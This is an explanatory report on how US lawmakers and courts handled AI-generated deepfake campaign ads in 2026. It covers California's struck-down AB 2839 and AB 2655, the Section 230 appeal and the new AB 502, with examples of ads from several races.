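# Rules on AI-generated content in election campaigns: California, Utah and the other US states in 2026

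## What did lawmakers propose in August 2026, and what prompted it?

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, sound and video from a short written description. American campaigns had experimented with it for a few years, but they first used it heavily in the midterm elections of November 2026, which filled every seat in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most governorships. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, estimated that campaigns spent more than $137 million in this cycle on ads generated or enhanced with AI, up from $50,000 in the 2024 elections. Republican candidates and groups accounted for 88 percent of the money, as Shuham reported in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (2026). The estimate could overstate or understate the use of AI, because "enhanced" can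 include an ad with a single AI-made shot, while videos that supporters post on social media for free are probably not counted.

Democrats used the technology too, though less than Republicans did. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (June 2026) has examples from both parties. Jasmine Crockett, who ran in the Democratic primary for the Senate in Texas, used AI to make the crowd look bigger in one of her ads. Harry Dunn, a Democrat running for Congress in Maryland, briefly showed AI-generated men in suits labelled "Crypto" and "AIPAC" throwing golden basketballs at a carnival hoop. In a Republican primary in Kentucky, an attack ad used AI to show Rep. Thomas Massie dining, holding hands and checking into a hotel with two left-wing congresswomen, and Massie's side responded with an AI-generated elephant in a MAGA cap. Some of these campaigns told viewers they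 had used AI, although federal law did not require it.

Over the summer, lawmakers from California, Utah and Oklahoma moved to write rules on AI-generated campaign content. Thirty-one states already had laws on election deepfakes, according to *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine*, an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal newsletter WSJ Free Expression.

### Deepfakes, AI-generated ads and two kinds of law

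A deepfake is audio, video or an image digitally made or altered to seem like a real record of something a person did not say or do. The words in it can be real. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, released a video that appeared to show James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading his old social media posts aloud. Talarico had written the posts but had never read them on camera, so the video was a deepfake.

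An AI-generated ad is any campaign ad made wholly or partly with generative AI, whether or not it could fool anyone. Burt Jones, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, ran one that shows his opponent blowing up a hot air balloon by mouth. Many AI-generated ads are not deepfakes, though journalists often use "deepfake" for both, and Axios put examples of each under the same headline. It is also getting harder to tell which ads count as AI-generated. Tani (2026), in *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers*, predicted that AI tools may soon be so built into ordinary editing software that separating what a human "made" from the rest will be nearly pointless. If so, a rule that covers every use of AI would cover almost every ad.

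State laws on election deepfakes mostly come in two forms. One is a disclosure law, which allows a deepfake if it carries a label saying that it was made or altered with AI. New York's disclosure law requires a label directly on the media, in an easily readable font, that says "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated." Satire and parody are exempt, as the technology news site 404 Media reported. Democrats in the state asked election officials to investigate an ad by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, for allegedly lacking the label, and Blakeman replied that the ad was satire.

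A prohibition law forbids certain election deepfakes even when they are labeled. Texas passed one in 2019. According to the television station KEYT, it is a misdemeanor there, punishable by up to a year in jail, to create a deepfake video and get it published or distributed within 30 days of an election, if the creator intends to deceive and to either hurt a candidate or influence the result. The regulated period, when the law applies, began in early October for the November 2026 election. A campaign could release a deepfake in August or September without violating the Texas law, provided nobody distributed it again in the last month before the election.

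### The ads that set off the debate

Charles Curran, an AI filmmaker with a production company called Menace Studio, made two of the four ads that featured most in the argument. In May 2026 he posted a 99-second video about the race for mayor of Los Angeles, in which Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star whose house had burned down in the city's fires, was challenging the incumbent, Karen Bass. TheWrap's *AI-Generated Spencer Pratt Ad Sees Gavin Newsom Eat Cake* describes the video's Los Angeles as a Gotham City ruled by aristocrats in wigs. Residents in a ballroom beg for help with homelessness and with rebuilding their homes, while Gov. Gavin Newsom eats cake, former Vice President Kamala Harris swigs vodka and Bass looks on in the Joker's makeup. Another candidate, Nithya Raman, is a puppet. Pratt arrives as a Batman-like hero, a small boy throws a tomato at Bass, and a food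 fight follows.

Pratt's campaign said it had not commissioned the video. Pratt reposted it, and by early June it had more than 5 million views on X, according to Time (2026). CBS News' *AI video featuring LA mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt sparks debate* reported that no campaign committee had released it and nobody had disclosed who, if anyone, funded it. Pratt's AI videos also had no AI labels, according to the politics blog FiftyPlusOne (2026). California law may not have required any, partly because the state's disclosure rules have an exception for satire, which the Miami Herald (2026) discussed in connection with these videos. Viewers seem unlikely to have mistaken this one for real footage, and an expert who spoke to CBS News thought most voters could tell that such viral videos are AI.

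Other supporters copied the method, making videos that showed Pratt as a Jedi fighting Bass as Darth Vader, or rolling Bass down the street in a dumpster. Another of their videos showed a scene that could really happen, in which four women finish a pilates class and confess to each other, one by one, that they are voting for Pratt. It drew nearly 2 million views on X. A rule about fake candidates would not cover it because it attributes no words to any politician.

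Curran's next client was Steve Hilton, the Republican nominee for governor of California. The Washington Examiner's *Spencer Pratt AI ad creator makes ad for Steve Hilton* identified Curran as the maker of Hilton's ad "The People vs The Machine". Hilton opened his general election campaign against the Democrat Xavier Becerra on July 22, as Blood (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The new ads were out by July 24, when Welborn (2026) praised them in *Enough Is Enough* on the conservative blog HotAir. In "The People vs The Machine", Hilton rescues California from a literal machine that the state's Democratic establishment operates. The ad also depicts Newsom, whom term limits kept off the ballot, so a statute that protects only candidates would not protect him.

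Hilton's ad is as plainly a fantasy as the earlier Batman video, but it came from a candidate's campaign rather than from a fan with a following. It also told viewers that it used AI. California Courts Newsroom's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026), an item in the state judiciary's news digest, calls it a "disclosed campaign video".

The American Principles Project, a conservative advocacy group, released the third ad in early August to help Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee, against Talarico in Texas. It remakes the famous "daisy girl" ad of 1964, in which Lyndon Johnson's campaign cut from a small girl pulling petals off a flower to a warning of nuclear war. In the remake, the girl lies in a hospital bed wearing an oxygen mask. A doctor, revealed to be an AI-generated Talarico, tells her to "keep counting", according to Raw Story's *'Jail time' calls surge as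 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026). A narrator then says that "the trans industry" preys on confused children. Talarico responded with an ad saying he did not support sex change surgery for children. It is unclear from press accounts whether the remake carried an AI label.

A viewer could easily believe that the face in the ad was Talarico's. Viewers are less likely to believe that a camera had caught Talarico, a state legislator and seminarian, preparing to operate on a child, because the whole ad is staged, from the meadow to the quotation of a 60-year-old commercial. The ad's message, that Talarico wants such operations, might still mislead people, but an ad can spread that message with actors, drawings or a plain voiceover.

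The fourth ad is the oldest and most closely resembles real footage. In November 2025, Rep. Mike Collins was one of several Republicans competing to run for the Senate in Georgia. His campaign animated the official portrait of the sitting Democratic senator, Jon Ossoff, to speak lines the campaign had written, in an AI copy of Ossoff's voice. "I just voted to keep the government shut down," the fake Ossoff says. He adds that the shutdown is said to hurt farmers but that he wouldn't know, having "only seen a farm on Instagram".

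*Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025), an Atlanta Journal-Constitution column, begins with a phone call from the columnist's friend, who had seen the clip and could not believe that Ossoff would talk like that. The columnist thought the picture looked real enough and that only the over-the-top script gave cause for doubt. The clip carried a label, but viewers on a phone had to open the video to full screen and then tap again to clear away the caption covering it. This one anecdote doesn't measure how many people the clip fooled, but it shows that a labeled clip can still confuse a viewer.

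AJC's *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025) reports that when the newspaper asked Georgia's leading Senate campaigns to pledge not to use deepfakes that fabricate an opponent's words, only Ossoff's agreed outright. Collins's campaign promised to go on using "all methods permissible under the law". Georgia law allowed a wide range of methods. The state House had twice passed bills that would have required disclosure and banned AI videos in the 60 days before an election, but both had died in the state Senate. The two legislators behind the bills had endorsed Collins.

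### Obvious fantasy and imitation of real footage

The Pratt and Hilton videos are obvious fantasy, while the Ossoff clip imitates real footage. The daisy remake is also fantasy, but a less clear case, because it puts a realistic copy of a living candidate in an invented drama.

Most of the legal dispute depends on this division. The First Amendment strongly protects parody, exaggeration and even much false speech about public figures, but courts treat fraud as unprotected. Viewers can recognize a Batman costume as a joke, but they have no such cue with a talking Senate portrait, and the case for regulating it rests on the claim that it works by deceiving people. In 2025, a federal judge struck down a California ban on deceptive election deepfakes, largely because it also covered parody and satire.

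The division is useful but imperfect. WSJ Free Expression points out that a video can look and sound exactly like a real politician and still be clearly fictitious to a reasonable viewer, with or without a label. An example came from Texas in June, when a pro-Trump group called Citizens for Sanity announced a six-figure purchase of airtime for an ad in which a lifelike Talarico, in a dress, sings about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things".

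Paxton's own campaign produced a harder case by early September. In its ad "King James", an AI-generated Talarico delivers a monologue that opens with the words "In the beginning, God was nonbinary". Talarico had said that God is nonbinary, explaining that he meant God transcends gender. The campaign took such remarks out of context, changed some of the wording and combined them into a speech that Talarico never gave, according to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton's new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026). Paxton then appears on screen to approve the message, so viewers learn who is behind the ad but cannot tell which sentences are Talarico's. The ad seems to imitate real footage, and it contains enough truth that the campaign could defend almost any single line.

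A more basic objection to drawing the line at deception is that an ad may do harm without fooling anyone. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) quotes Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, who argues that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings even when they know the scene is synthetic. If O'Connor is right, the fantasies can do harm too, and labels won't stop the imitations from doing it. That doesn't mean a legislature may ban either, since attack ads have always been meant to leave voters with a low opinion of an opponent.

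Voters seem to object to the imitation itself more than to a missing label. In a poll of 1,568 likely voters by the AAPC Foundation, a nonprofit with ties to the trade association of political consultants, around nine in ten called it "completely unacceptable" to use AI to show an opponent saying something they never said, whether or not the video disclosed the AI. A disclosure law permits such videos as long as they are labeled.

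### Two tracks from California

News stories in August 2026 described "California lawmakers" trying to regulate AI in campaigns, a phrase that covers two groups with different powers. Sen. Adam Schiff and Rep. Ro Khanna, Democrats who represent California in Congress, back the AI Ads Act, a bill that would amend the federal law governing campaigns for federal office. The state legislature makes California's own election law, and its bill was AB 502.

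The AI Ads Act is a poor match for the ads that supposedly prompted it. Sen. Adam Schiff describes the bill as a measure for federal campaigns, but Pratt was running for mayor and Hilton for governor. Schiff also wrote in an op-ed, which his office published as *In New Sacramento Bee Op-Ed, Sen. Schiff Calls for New Guardrails*, that the bill would not ban the two men's videos because they do not pretend to come from their opponents' campaigns or to show actual footage of the opponents. His example of an ad that comes very close to the line or crosses it was the Ossoff deepfake, from a federal race outside California.

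WSJ Free Expression read the timing as partisan, noting that Democrats were seeking limits just as AI videos had lifted two unlikely Republicans in their own state. The chronology only partly supports this. The 2026 ads can explain why Schiff revived the bill, but he had first introduced it in 2024, as a member of the House. He also paired it with a second bill that would make influencers disclose payments from campaigns. Its main inspiration was a Democrat, the billionaire Tom Steyer, who ran in the primary for governor and paid for most of the influencer posts in that race, with some creators receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars. Still, Republicans accounted for nearly nine tenths of spending on AI ads, so any limit on them would have affected Republicans more, whatever its sponsors intended.

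State law sets the rules for governors' and mayors' races, so the proposals that mattered for races like Hilton's or Pratt's were those in the California legislature. Lawmakers there had to take account of the 2025 ruling against their earlier ban.

### Timeline, July to December 2026

- **July 22–24:** Hilton opens the general election campaign in California and releases the new AI-generated ads.
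- **July 26:** Tani reports that Schiff plans to introduce two bills on political advertising the next day.
- **July 30:** Schiff reintroduces the AI Ads Act, which would extend the federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation (falsely claiming to speak or raise money for a candidate, party or committee) to AI-generated content. The date is the one WSJ Free Expression gives.
- **Early August:** The American Principles Project releases the daisy remake in Texas.
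- **August, Sacramento:** The California legislature has AB 502 before it, a bill on "materially deceptive content", the state's legal term for digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record.
- **August 24:** Utah lawmakers, too late to change anything for the midterms, are looking to their 2027 session to set limits on AI in campaigns, as Rikard-Bell reports in *It's too late for the midterms, but Utah lawmakers want AI out* (2026).
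- **Summer, Oklahoma:** Lawmakers there deliberate on rules of their own for AI in campaigns.
- **Early September:** Paxton's campaign releases "King James".
- **November 3:** Election Day.
- **November 20:** Amos (2026), in *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising*, looks back on a season of AI ads in which some were comical and others polarizing.
- **November 29:** Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, is moving up to the state Senate. Earlier in the year that chamber had let Fiefia's bill on the most advanced AI models die after a letter from the Trump administration.
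- **Early December:** Utah's 2027 session, the next opening for the state's campaign rules, is still some weeks away.

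## Why did a federal court strike down California's 2024 deepfake laws?

On September 17, 2024, seven weeks before the presidential election, Gov. Gavin Newsom signed three bills on AI in campaigns. Within a year, John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, ruled against two of them. AB 2839 banned people from distributing certain election deepfakes, and Mendez held that it violated the First Amendment. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label such content, and he held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The third law, AB 2355, requires labels on AI-generated ads, and nobody in the case challenged it.

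### The three laws

The bills built on a 2019 California law against election deepfakes, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (2024). AB 2839 lengthened the regulated period and covered fakes of more kinds of people. It applied to the 2024 election because it was an urgency statute, which in California needs a two-thirds vote in each house and takes effect when signed.

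The California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025), the state's defense of AB 2839, gives the fullest account of the law's clauses. To violate the law, a person had to knowingly and with malice distribute an ad or other "election communication" containing materially deceptive content, meaning a fake that could pass for an authentic record. Malice meant knowing that the content was false or recklessly ignoring whether it was. An election communication could be any public message, paid or unpaid, about a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or the count. Brightening a photo or removing background noise did not count as deception.

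The content also had to be reasonably likely to cause a particular harm. For fakes of candidates, that meant hurting a candidate's reputation or "electoral prospects". For fakes of election officials, elected officials and voting equipment, it meant undermining confidence in a result. The rules applied from 120 days before an election, and for fakes of election officials or equipment they continued until 60 days afterwards.

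For most speakers, AB 2839 was a prohibition law. If a California campaign had released something like the Ossoff clip in the fall of 2024, its small label would not have protected the campaign. Labels mattered only for candidates who made deepfakes of themselves, for news outlets and for satire or parody. Candidates, committees, election officials and any "recipient", meaning anyone who had seen or heard the content, could sue violators. They could seek damages and an injunction, a court order to stop distributing the content. They had to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil suits require.

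According to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to give Californians an easy way to report materially deceptive content and to answer each report within 36 hours. In the last 120 days before an election, a platform had to remove content that met the law's definition within 72 hours of the report, along with any near-identical copies it found or heard about. Before that, starting six months before the election, it only had to label the content. Candidates, officials and government lawyers could sue to force a platform to comply, but AB 2655 gave nobody a way to sue a platform for removing too much. Satire and parody were exempt, though the law did not define either.

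AB 2355 requires political committees, the organizations that raise and spend campaign money, to put a notice on ads that use AI-generated or substantially altered content. The Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign finance watchdog, can ask a court to order compliance or use its other powers. Since none of the lawsuits challenged AB 2355, it presumably still applied in 2026. It probably would not have covered the Batman video about Spencer Pratt, because no campaign committee released it.

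### The Harris parody

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock version of Kamala Harris's first presidential campaign ad, with an AI copy of her voice laid over campaign-style footage. The fake Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and a "deep state puppet". Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk reposted it the same day, and it passed 100 million views, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026).

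Two days later Newsom wrote that the video "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks to make it so. On the day he signed the bills, he announced he had just made the video illegal in California. This caused trouble for the state's lawyers, who later had to argue that the law did not generally cover parody.

Kohls's lawyers sued minutes after the signing, as they recount in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). On October 2, 15 days after AB 2839 took effect, Mendez blocked it with a preliminary injunction, and California did not appeal. The satirical website The Babylon Bee, California attorney Kelly Chang Rickert (who had wanted to repost the Harris video), X and the video platform Rumble then sued as well. The court combined the four cases, and both sides asked for a final decision without a trial.

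### Which speech the law singled out

Mendez struck down AB 2839 on August 29, 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, an opinion of the U.S. District Court, E.D. California. He first considered whether the law was "content-based", meaning that it applied to speech because of its topic or message. AB 2839 applied only to false speech about candidates, officials and voting, and the state agreed that it was content-based.

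Mendez also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate or damaged confidence in an election but not flattering ones. He found that it discriminated by speaker too. Candidates could post labeled deepfakes of themselves and broadcasters could show labeled deepfakes, but ordinary critics of a candidate generally could not post deepfakes even with a label. Broadcasters and websites were also exempt from damages.

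Defamation law is one-sided in the same way, since nobody can sue over a flattering lie. The ruling therefore depended heavily on whether AB 2839 was limited to the kinds of false speech that governments have always been able to punish.

California argued that its law mostly covered kinds of lies that states may already punish. The law required proof of malice, under the same standard that public figures must meet when they sue for defamation. The state also argued that a campaign that fakes a video of its opponent is lying to gain something, namely votes. The California Attorney General compared this to lying to obtain a farm's records, which the federal appeals court for the western states had allowed Idaho to punish.

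Mendez relied on *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. The case established that a lie does not lose First Amendment protection just because the speaker knows it is false. To punish a lie, the government typically has to point to a specific harm or to something the liar gained. Defamation and fraud meet that condition, but Mendez held that AB 2839 covered more speech than either. It required only that a fake be "reasonably likely" to do harm, and harm to a candidate's electoral chances was enough, even without harm to their reputation. It also did not require, as fraud does, that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result.

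AB 2839 differed most from defamation law in who could sue. Only the person defamed can sue for defamation, but AB 2839 let any viewer sue, even over a repost. Mendez thought this would invite malicious suits and scare people out of lawful speech. Even the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which filed a brief on the state's side, conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than older laws against impersonating officials or misusing someone's likeness. This problem seems the easiest for a legislature to fix, since it could let fewer people sue.

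### Strict scrutiny

AB 2839 regulated speech based on its content and fell outside the long-standing exceptions to free-speech protection, so it had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. Under that test, the state must show that a law serves a compelling interest in the way that restricts speech least. California agreed that strict scrutiny applied but argued that AB 2839 was one of the rare laws that pass it.

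Mendez sided with the state on the first half, concluding that deepfakes put elections at risk and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. The state's best example was from January 2024, when a political consultant paid for phone calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Mendez also accepted much of the evidence from the state's expert, who said that deepfakes can confuse voters, make them distrust elections and lead some to stay home. The expert cited a database of political deepfakes with more than 800 entries.

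The court struck down AB 2839 because it was not narrowly tailored. California had argued that the law was already narrow because it required malice, covered only listed subjects and applied for a limited period. The state also argued that counterspeech, meaning debunking and other replies, could not do the same job. Its expert said that deepfakes are "sticky", meaning that they continue to affect people who know they are fake. They also spread faster than corrections, often through encrypted messages and private groups that officials cannot see. Close to an election, a voter may cast a ballot before hearing that a video was fake.

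Mendez held that California had not shown that alternatives such as lawsuits and fact-checking would fail, and had not explored them before "jumping to complete censorship". People whose reputations suffer can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. The challengers' expert, John Ayers, gave evidence that platforms were already adopting fact-checking tools that work at scale. His examples were Community Notes, the corrections that users of X write for each other's posts, and Grok, X's AI chatbot.

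This is probably the most debatable part of the opinion. Ayers's evidence shows that such tools exist and are spreading, but not that they correct false beliefs before election day. Neither tool would have reached the people who picked up the phone in New Hampshire. Mendez did not directly address the state's point about timing.

The state's evidence also had gaps. Its expert conceded that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers is limited and that their effects on trust in elections are "understudied", as Alliance Defending Freedom pointed out on appeal. Christopher Lucas, another expert for the challengers, reviewed studies of deepfakes and found that their effects were small or statistically insignificant compared with those of false text. Strict scrutiny requires the state to prove its case, so evidence this uncertain favors the speaker.

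As a fallback, California argued that most uses of AB 2839 would involve real deception, such as fakes from foreign governments or robocalls that tell people not to vote. This mattered because the Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a court should strike down a whole speech law only if its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Mendez agreed that the law had some constitutional uses, where the speech was defamatory or fraudulent. But he held that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so in every use, so the constitutional uses could not save it. He added that the unconstitutional uses would regularly outweigh the constitutional ones anyway, but he did not examine them in detail.

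### Parody, labels and vague terms

The state's main defense on parody was that AB 2839 did not cover it, because nobody would think that a video of Donald Trump as Superman, or of Newsom taking the first step on the moon, was an authentic record. By the same logic, the law would not have covered a video of Pratt as Batman.

But a lot of parody works by close imitation, as the Harris video does. In 2024 California told the court that a voter could have concluded that the video was real, but at the August 2025 hearing the state's lawyer would not take a position on whether the law covered it. Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' jokes for the real thing, so the law could apply to them. The challengers' position was also slightly awkward. To contest the law they had to show that it covered their videos, which meant saying that people mistook them for real, yet on appeal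 they have also stressed that California never proved that such content deceived a single voter.

AB 2839 let parodists avoid liability by adding a notice that the media had been "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". The law set a minimum size for the text, and on many videos the notice would have filled the whole screen. Mendez wrote that such a label "would kill the joke". The state asked him to apply the milder test that courts use for campaign finance disclosures, such as the names of an ad's donors. Mendez refused, because comedy is creative expression and the government was telling comedians what to put in it. He noted that the appeals court had rejected a San Francisco rule whose warning would have taken up 20 percent of an ad.

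California then offered to drop the size requirement. Mendez replied that the remaining rule would require labels on satire but not on serious attempts to deceive, and that the state had shown no special interest in labeling jokes.

This matters for the many states with disclosure laws. Mendez objected to a huge label and to one that singled out humor and candidates' own content, and he contrasted this with "broadly requiring materially deceptive content to be labeled". His 2024 order also mentioned a labeling requirement as a possible less restrictive alternative to the ban. A general disclosure law with a modest label might therefore survive in his court, but it would still be hard to defend because he also held that strict scrutiny applies when a law forces people to add statements, even purely factual ones, to noncommercial speech.

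Finally, Mendez found AB 2839 too vague. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, people must be able to tell what a law forbids, and he thought nobody could reliably tell what is "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's electoral prospects. For example, a satirical AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders and an amnesty for undocumented immigrants might please the candidate's base but repel everyone else. The state's unwillingness to classify the Harris video also counted against it on this point.

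### What a narrower law could look like

Mendez sketched several alternatives, some of them taken from the challengers' briefs:

- The law could cover only false speech that causes a harm courts already recognize, such as interfering with voters, coercing them or intimidating them.
- It could cover only provably false statements about the time, place or manner of voting.
- It could let only candidates sue, and only when false speech that the First Amendment does not protect has actually harmed them.
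- The state could leave the speech alone and rely on fact-checking and replies. It could also pay for public education about AI or set up committees to combat false election content.

The first two designs suit the Biden robocall much better than the ads of 2026. The Ossoff clip attributed invented words to a senator, but it did not threaten anyone or give a false election date. The third design might cover it, but only if Ossoff could prove something close to defamation. So if Mendez is right, a state has good options against fakes that keep people from voting but rather poor ones against fakes that make an opponent look bad. The legislature responded to the ruling with AB 502.

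Mendez declared AB 2839 unconstitutional as a whole, but his injunction only bars the attorney general, the secretary of state and those acting with them from enforcing it "against the named Plaintiffs", who are Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. The order did not remove the law from the state's code, and it does not bind a private candidate who wants to sue someone else under it. Anyone sued could cite the opinion, and another judge might well follow it, but would not have to.

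### Section 230 and the platform law

Mendez ruled on AB 2655 first, from the bench on August 5, 2025, and on different grounds. He relied on Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. Its central clause says that nobody may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Another clause protects services that give users the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. A third overrides state laws inconsistent with these protections.

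The central clause applies only if the defendant runs an online service, the content comes from someone else, and the claim treats the service as a publisher. X and Rumble plainly met the first two conditions, so the case depended on the third. Mendez reasoned that deciding what to take down, as AB 2655 required, is a publisher's job, and that adding a label is similar to editing. The law's reporting system existed to serve the removal and labeling duties, so it failed along with them. It also conflicted with the clause on technical means, because a platform could face a lawsuit if the state found its reporting tool inadequate.

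Mendez was worried about the law's practical effects. At least 866 people would count as candidates in California in the 2026 elections, and a platform cannot know everything each of them has said. Rumble, whose users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, relies on human reviewers and said it knew of no tool that could identify materially deceptive content.

Some of the decisions would be hard. In August 2024 the Harris campaign's account posted five seconds of JD Vance saying that Democrats want to attack Republicans as anti-union and that "sometimes the shoe fits". The clip stopped just before Vance exempted himself and Trump. As X Corp. argued, it is unclear whether the law would cover the clip, because the words are real but the edit reverses their point. A platform would have 72 hours to decide and would face no penalty under the law for deleting too much, so it would be tempted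 to delete.

The legislature had expected a dispute over Section 230. The first version of AB 2655 had a clause that preserved platforms' rights under Section 230, but lawmakers removed it about a month later. The state Senate's Judiciary Committee then said the bill would probably face a challenge under that law.

The court entered judgment on August 20 and barred California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble. Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert do not run platforms, so they had challenged the law on constitutional grounds instead. They settled that part of the case for the time being, with California promising not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers, and the court left their claims undecided. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says the court never addressed AB 2655, which is true of Kohls's claims but not the platforms'.

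### The appeal

California appealed on September 19, 2025, to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (No. 25-6138). The appeal seems to concern only AB 2655. The questions presented in both of the challengers' briefs are all about that law, and the briefs cite the AB 2839 opinion only as a precedent. MediaPost's *California To Court* also describes the state as asking the court to revive AB 2655. California therefore appears to have accepted its loss on AB 2839, although this is not explicit in any of the court papers.

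The state filed its opening brief on January 12, 2026, and the challengers' replies quote three main arguments from it. California contends that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because they have no editorial choice and must remove or label any reported content that fits the definition. It adds that platforms need only respond to reports rather than search for deepfakes. It also says that any penalty would come from disobeying a statute, not from a decision about what to publish.

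X replies to the first argument by saying that taking away a publisher's choice is exactly what Section 230 forbids. On the second, X notes that the Ninth Circuit has applied Section 230 to duties to remove content as well as duties to monitor it, and that AB 2655 does require platforms to identify copies of content they have already removed. On the third, X points out that every statute creates a duty to obey it, so under the state's reasoning, Section 230 would never protect platforms from a claim based on a statute. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit applied Section 230 even to some claims under federal child pornography statutes.

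X seems to have the stronger argument. California's best point is about monitoring, because some Ninth Circuit cases focus on whether a law makes a platform monitor its users. But the same cases treat removing a user's post as a publisher's decision, and AB 2655 is mostly about removing posts.

Rumble and the content creators also ask the Ninth Circuit to hold that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, for much the same reasons that AB 2839 did. Outside groups filed eleven briefs supporting the challengers, according to Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X. One came from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026). Another, described in WLF's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026), argues that the First Amendment would lead to the same result even if Section 230 did not apply.

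The challengers filed their main briefs on March 11, 2026, and the Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled by early December. California has promised not to enforce AB 2655 until it does, so the big platforms faced no threat of enforcement under the law during the 2026 campaign. If the court overturns the judgment on Section 230, the promise ends, and a court will have to decide the First Amendment claims that Mendez put off.

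If AB 2655 were revived, it would also cost platforms more than it appeared in 2024. In August 2026, in a separate case between California and Meta, a Ninth Circuit panel held that a platform cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it protection under Section 230. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) criticized the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, arguing that platforms will have to fight long and expensive suits that Section 230 should have ended early. Under AB 2655, a platform could avoid that risk by taking down whatever a candidate reported.

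## What does California's AB 502 forbid, and what does it allow?

AB 502 forbids people to distribute certain deepfakes about California elections, mostly during the last 30 days before the vote. It rewrites AB 2839, which Mendez struck down in August 2025, but keeps that law's basic design. Both are mainly prohibitions, so adding a notice that a video "has been manipulated" does not make it legal to post a realistic fake of an opponent. Campaigns can still use obvious satire at any time, and AB 502 does not cover deepfakes of candidates that circulate only before the final month. Its wording on satire labels may also create a large loophole.

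### From a unanimous vote to an urgency statute

Gail Pellerin, the Democratic assemblymember who wrote AB 2839, introduced AB 502 in February 2025 with Marc Berman, who wrote the platform law AB 2655. At the time, Mendez had issued only a preliminary injunction against AB 2839, and the new bill looked like a modest fix. The Assembly passed it 75–0 in April on the consent calendar, a list of bills that members approve without debate, according to LegiScan's *CA AB502* (2026).

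Mendez's final ruling came on August 29. The Senate amended the bill six days later, and on September 8 Sen. Catherine Blakespear, who was handling it there, asked to move it to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote. The legislative history doesn't include a reason, but the bill's backers probably wanted time to deal with the ruling. The bill stayed there until June 25, 2026, when the Senate took it up and amended it again. The Batman video about Spencer Pratt had come out the previous month.

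The two biggest changes to the bill came after the final ruling. The Senate Judiciary Committee's July 2025 staff analysis, *AB 502 (Pellerin)* (2025), describes a regulated period of 120 days and no change to the old test of whether a fake was likely to do harm. By August 2026, lawmakers had cut the period to 30 days and replaced the harm test with a test of whether the fake would matter to voters. They had also made the bill an urgency statute so that it would apply to the November 3 election.

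The bill needed a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate passed it 30–9 on August 25, with 27 votes required, and the Assembly agreed to the Senate's changes 61–17 on August 30, with 54 required. Newsom signed it on September 19, and it took effect immediately.

In 2024 Newsom linked AB 2839 to a parody of Kamala Harris, and that link later embarrassed the state's lawyers. The signing of AB 502 drew much less attention to deepfakes. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference* (2026) covers a package of bills, the main one making it a felony to seize ballots before officials certify the results. It describes AB 502 in a single sentence, as a change to existing law.

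### Supporters and opponents

Pellerin argued for the bill on August 28 before the Assembly Elections Committee, which she chairs. She said that deepfakes can quickly deceive voters, discourage them from voting and weaken faith in elections, and that the changes would make it easier for a court to uphold the law. The transcript is in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Elections* (2026). The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a project of the good-government group California Common Cause, sponsored the bill. Its witness, Leora Gershenzon, told the committee that people can now make completely authentic-looking deepfakes for almost nothing and that these can go viral in minutes. Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office had lost the case over AB 2839, also supported the bill.

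The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, opposed the bill in a joint letter in 2025. They argued that it still forced labels onto protected speech and punished people who merely republish a fake. They also objected to its treatment of parody, which they said the First Amendment protects "regardless of whether a person gets the joke". They wrote the letter before the 30-day period and the new test were added, but the final law contains all the provisions they opposed.

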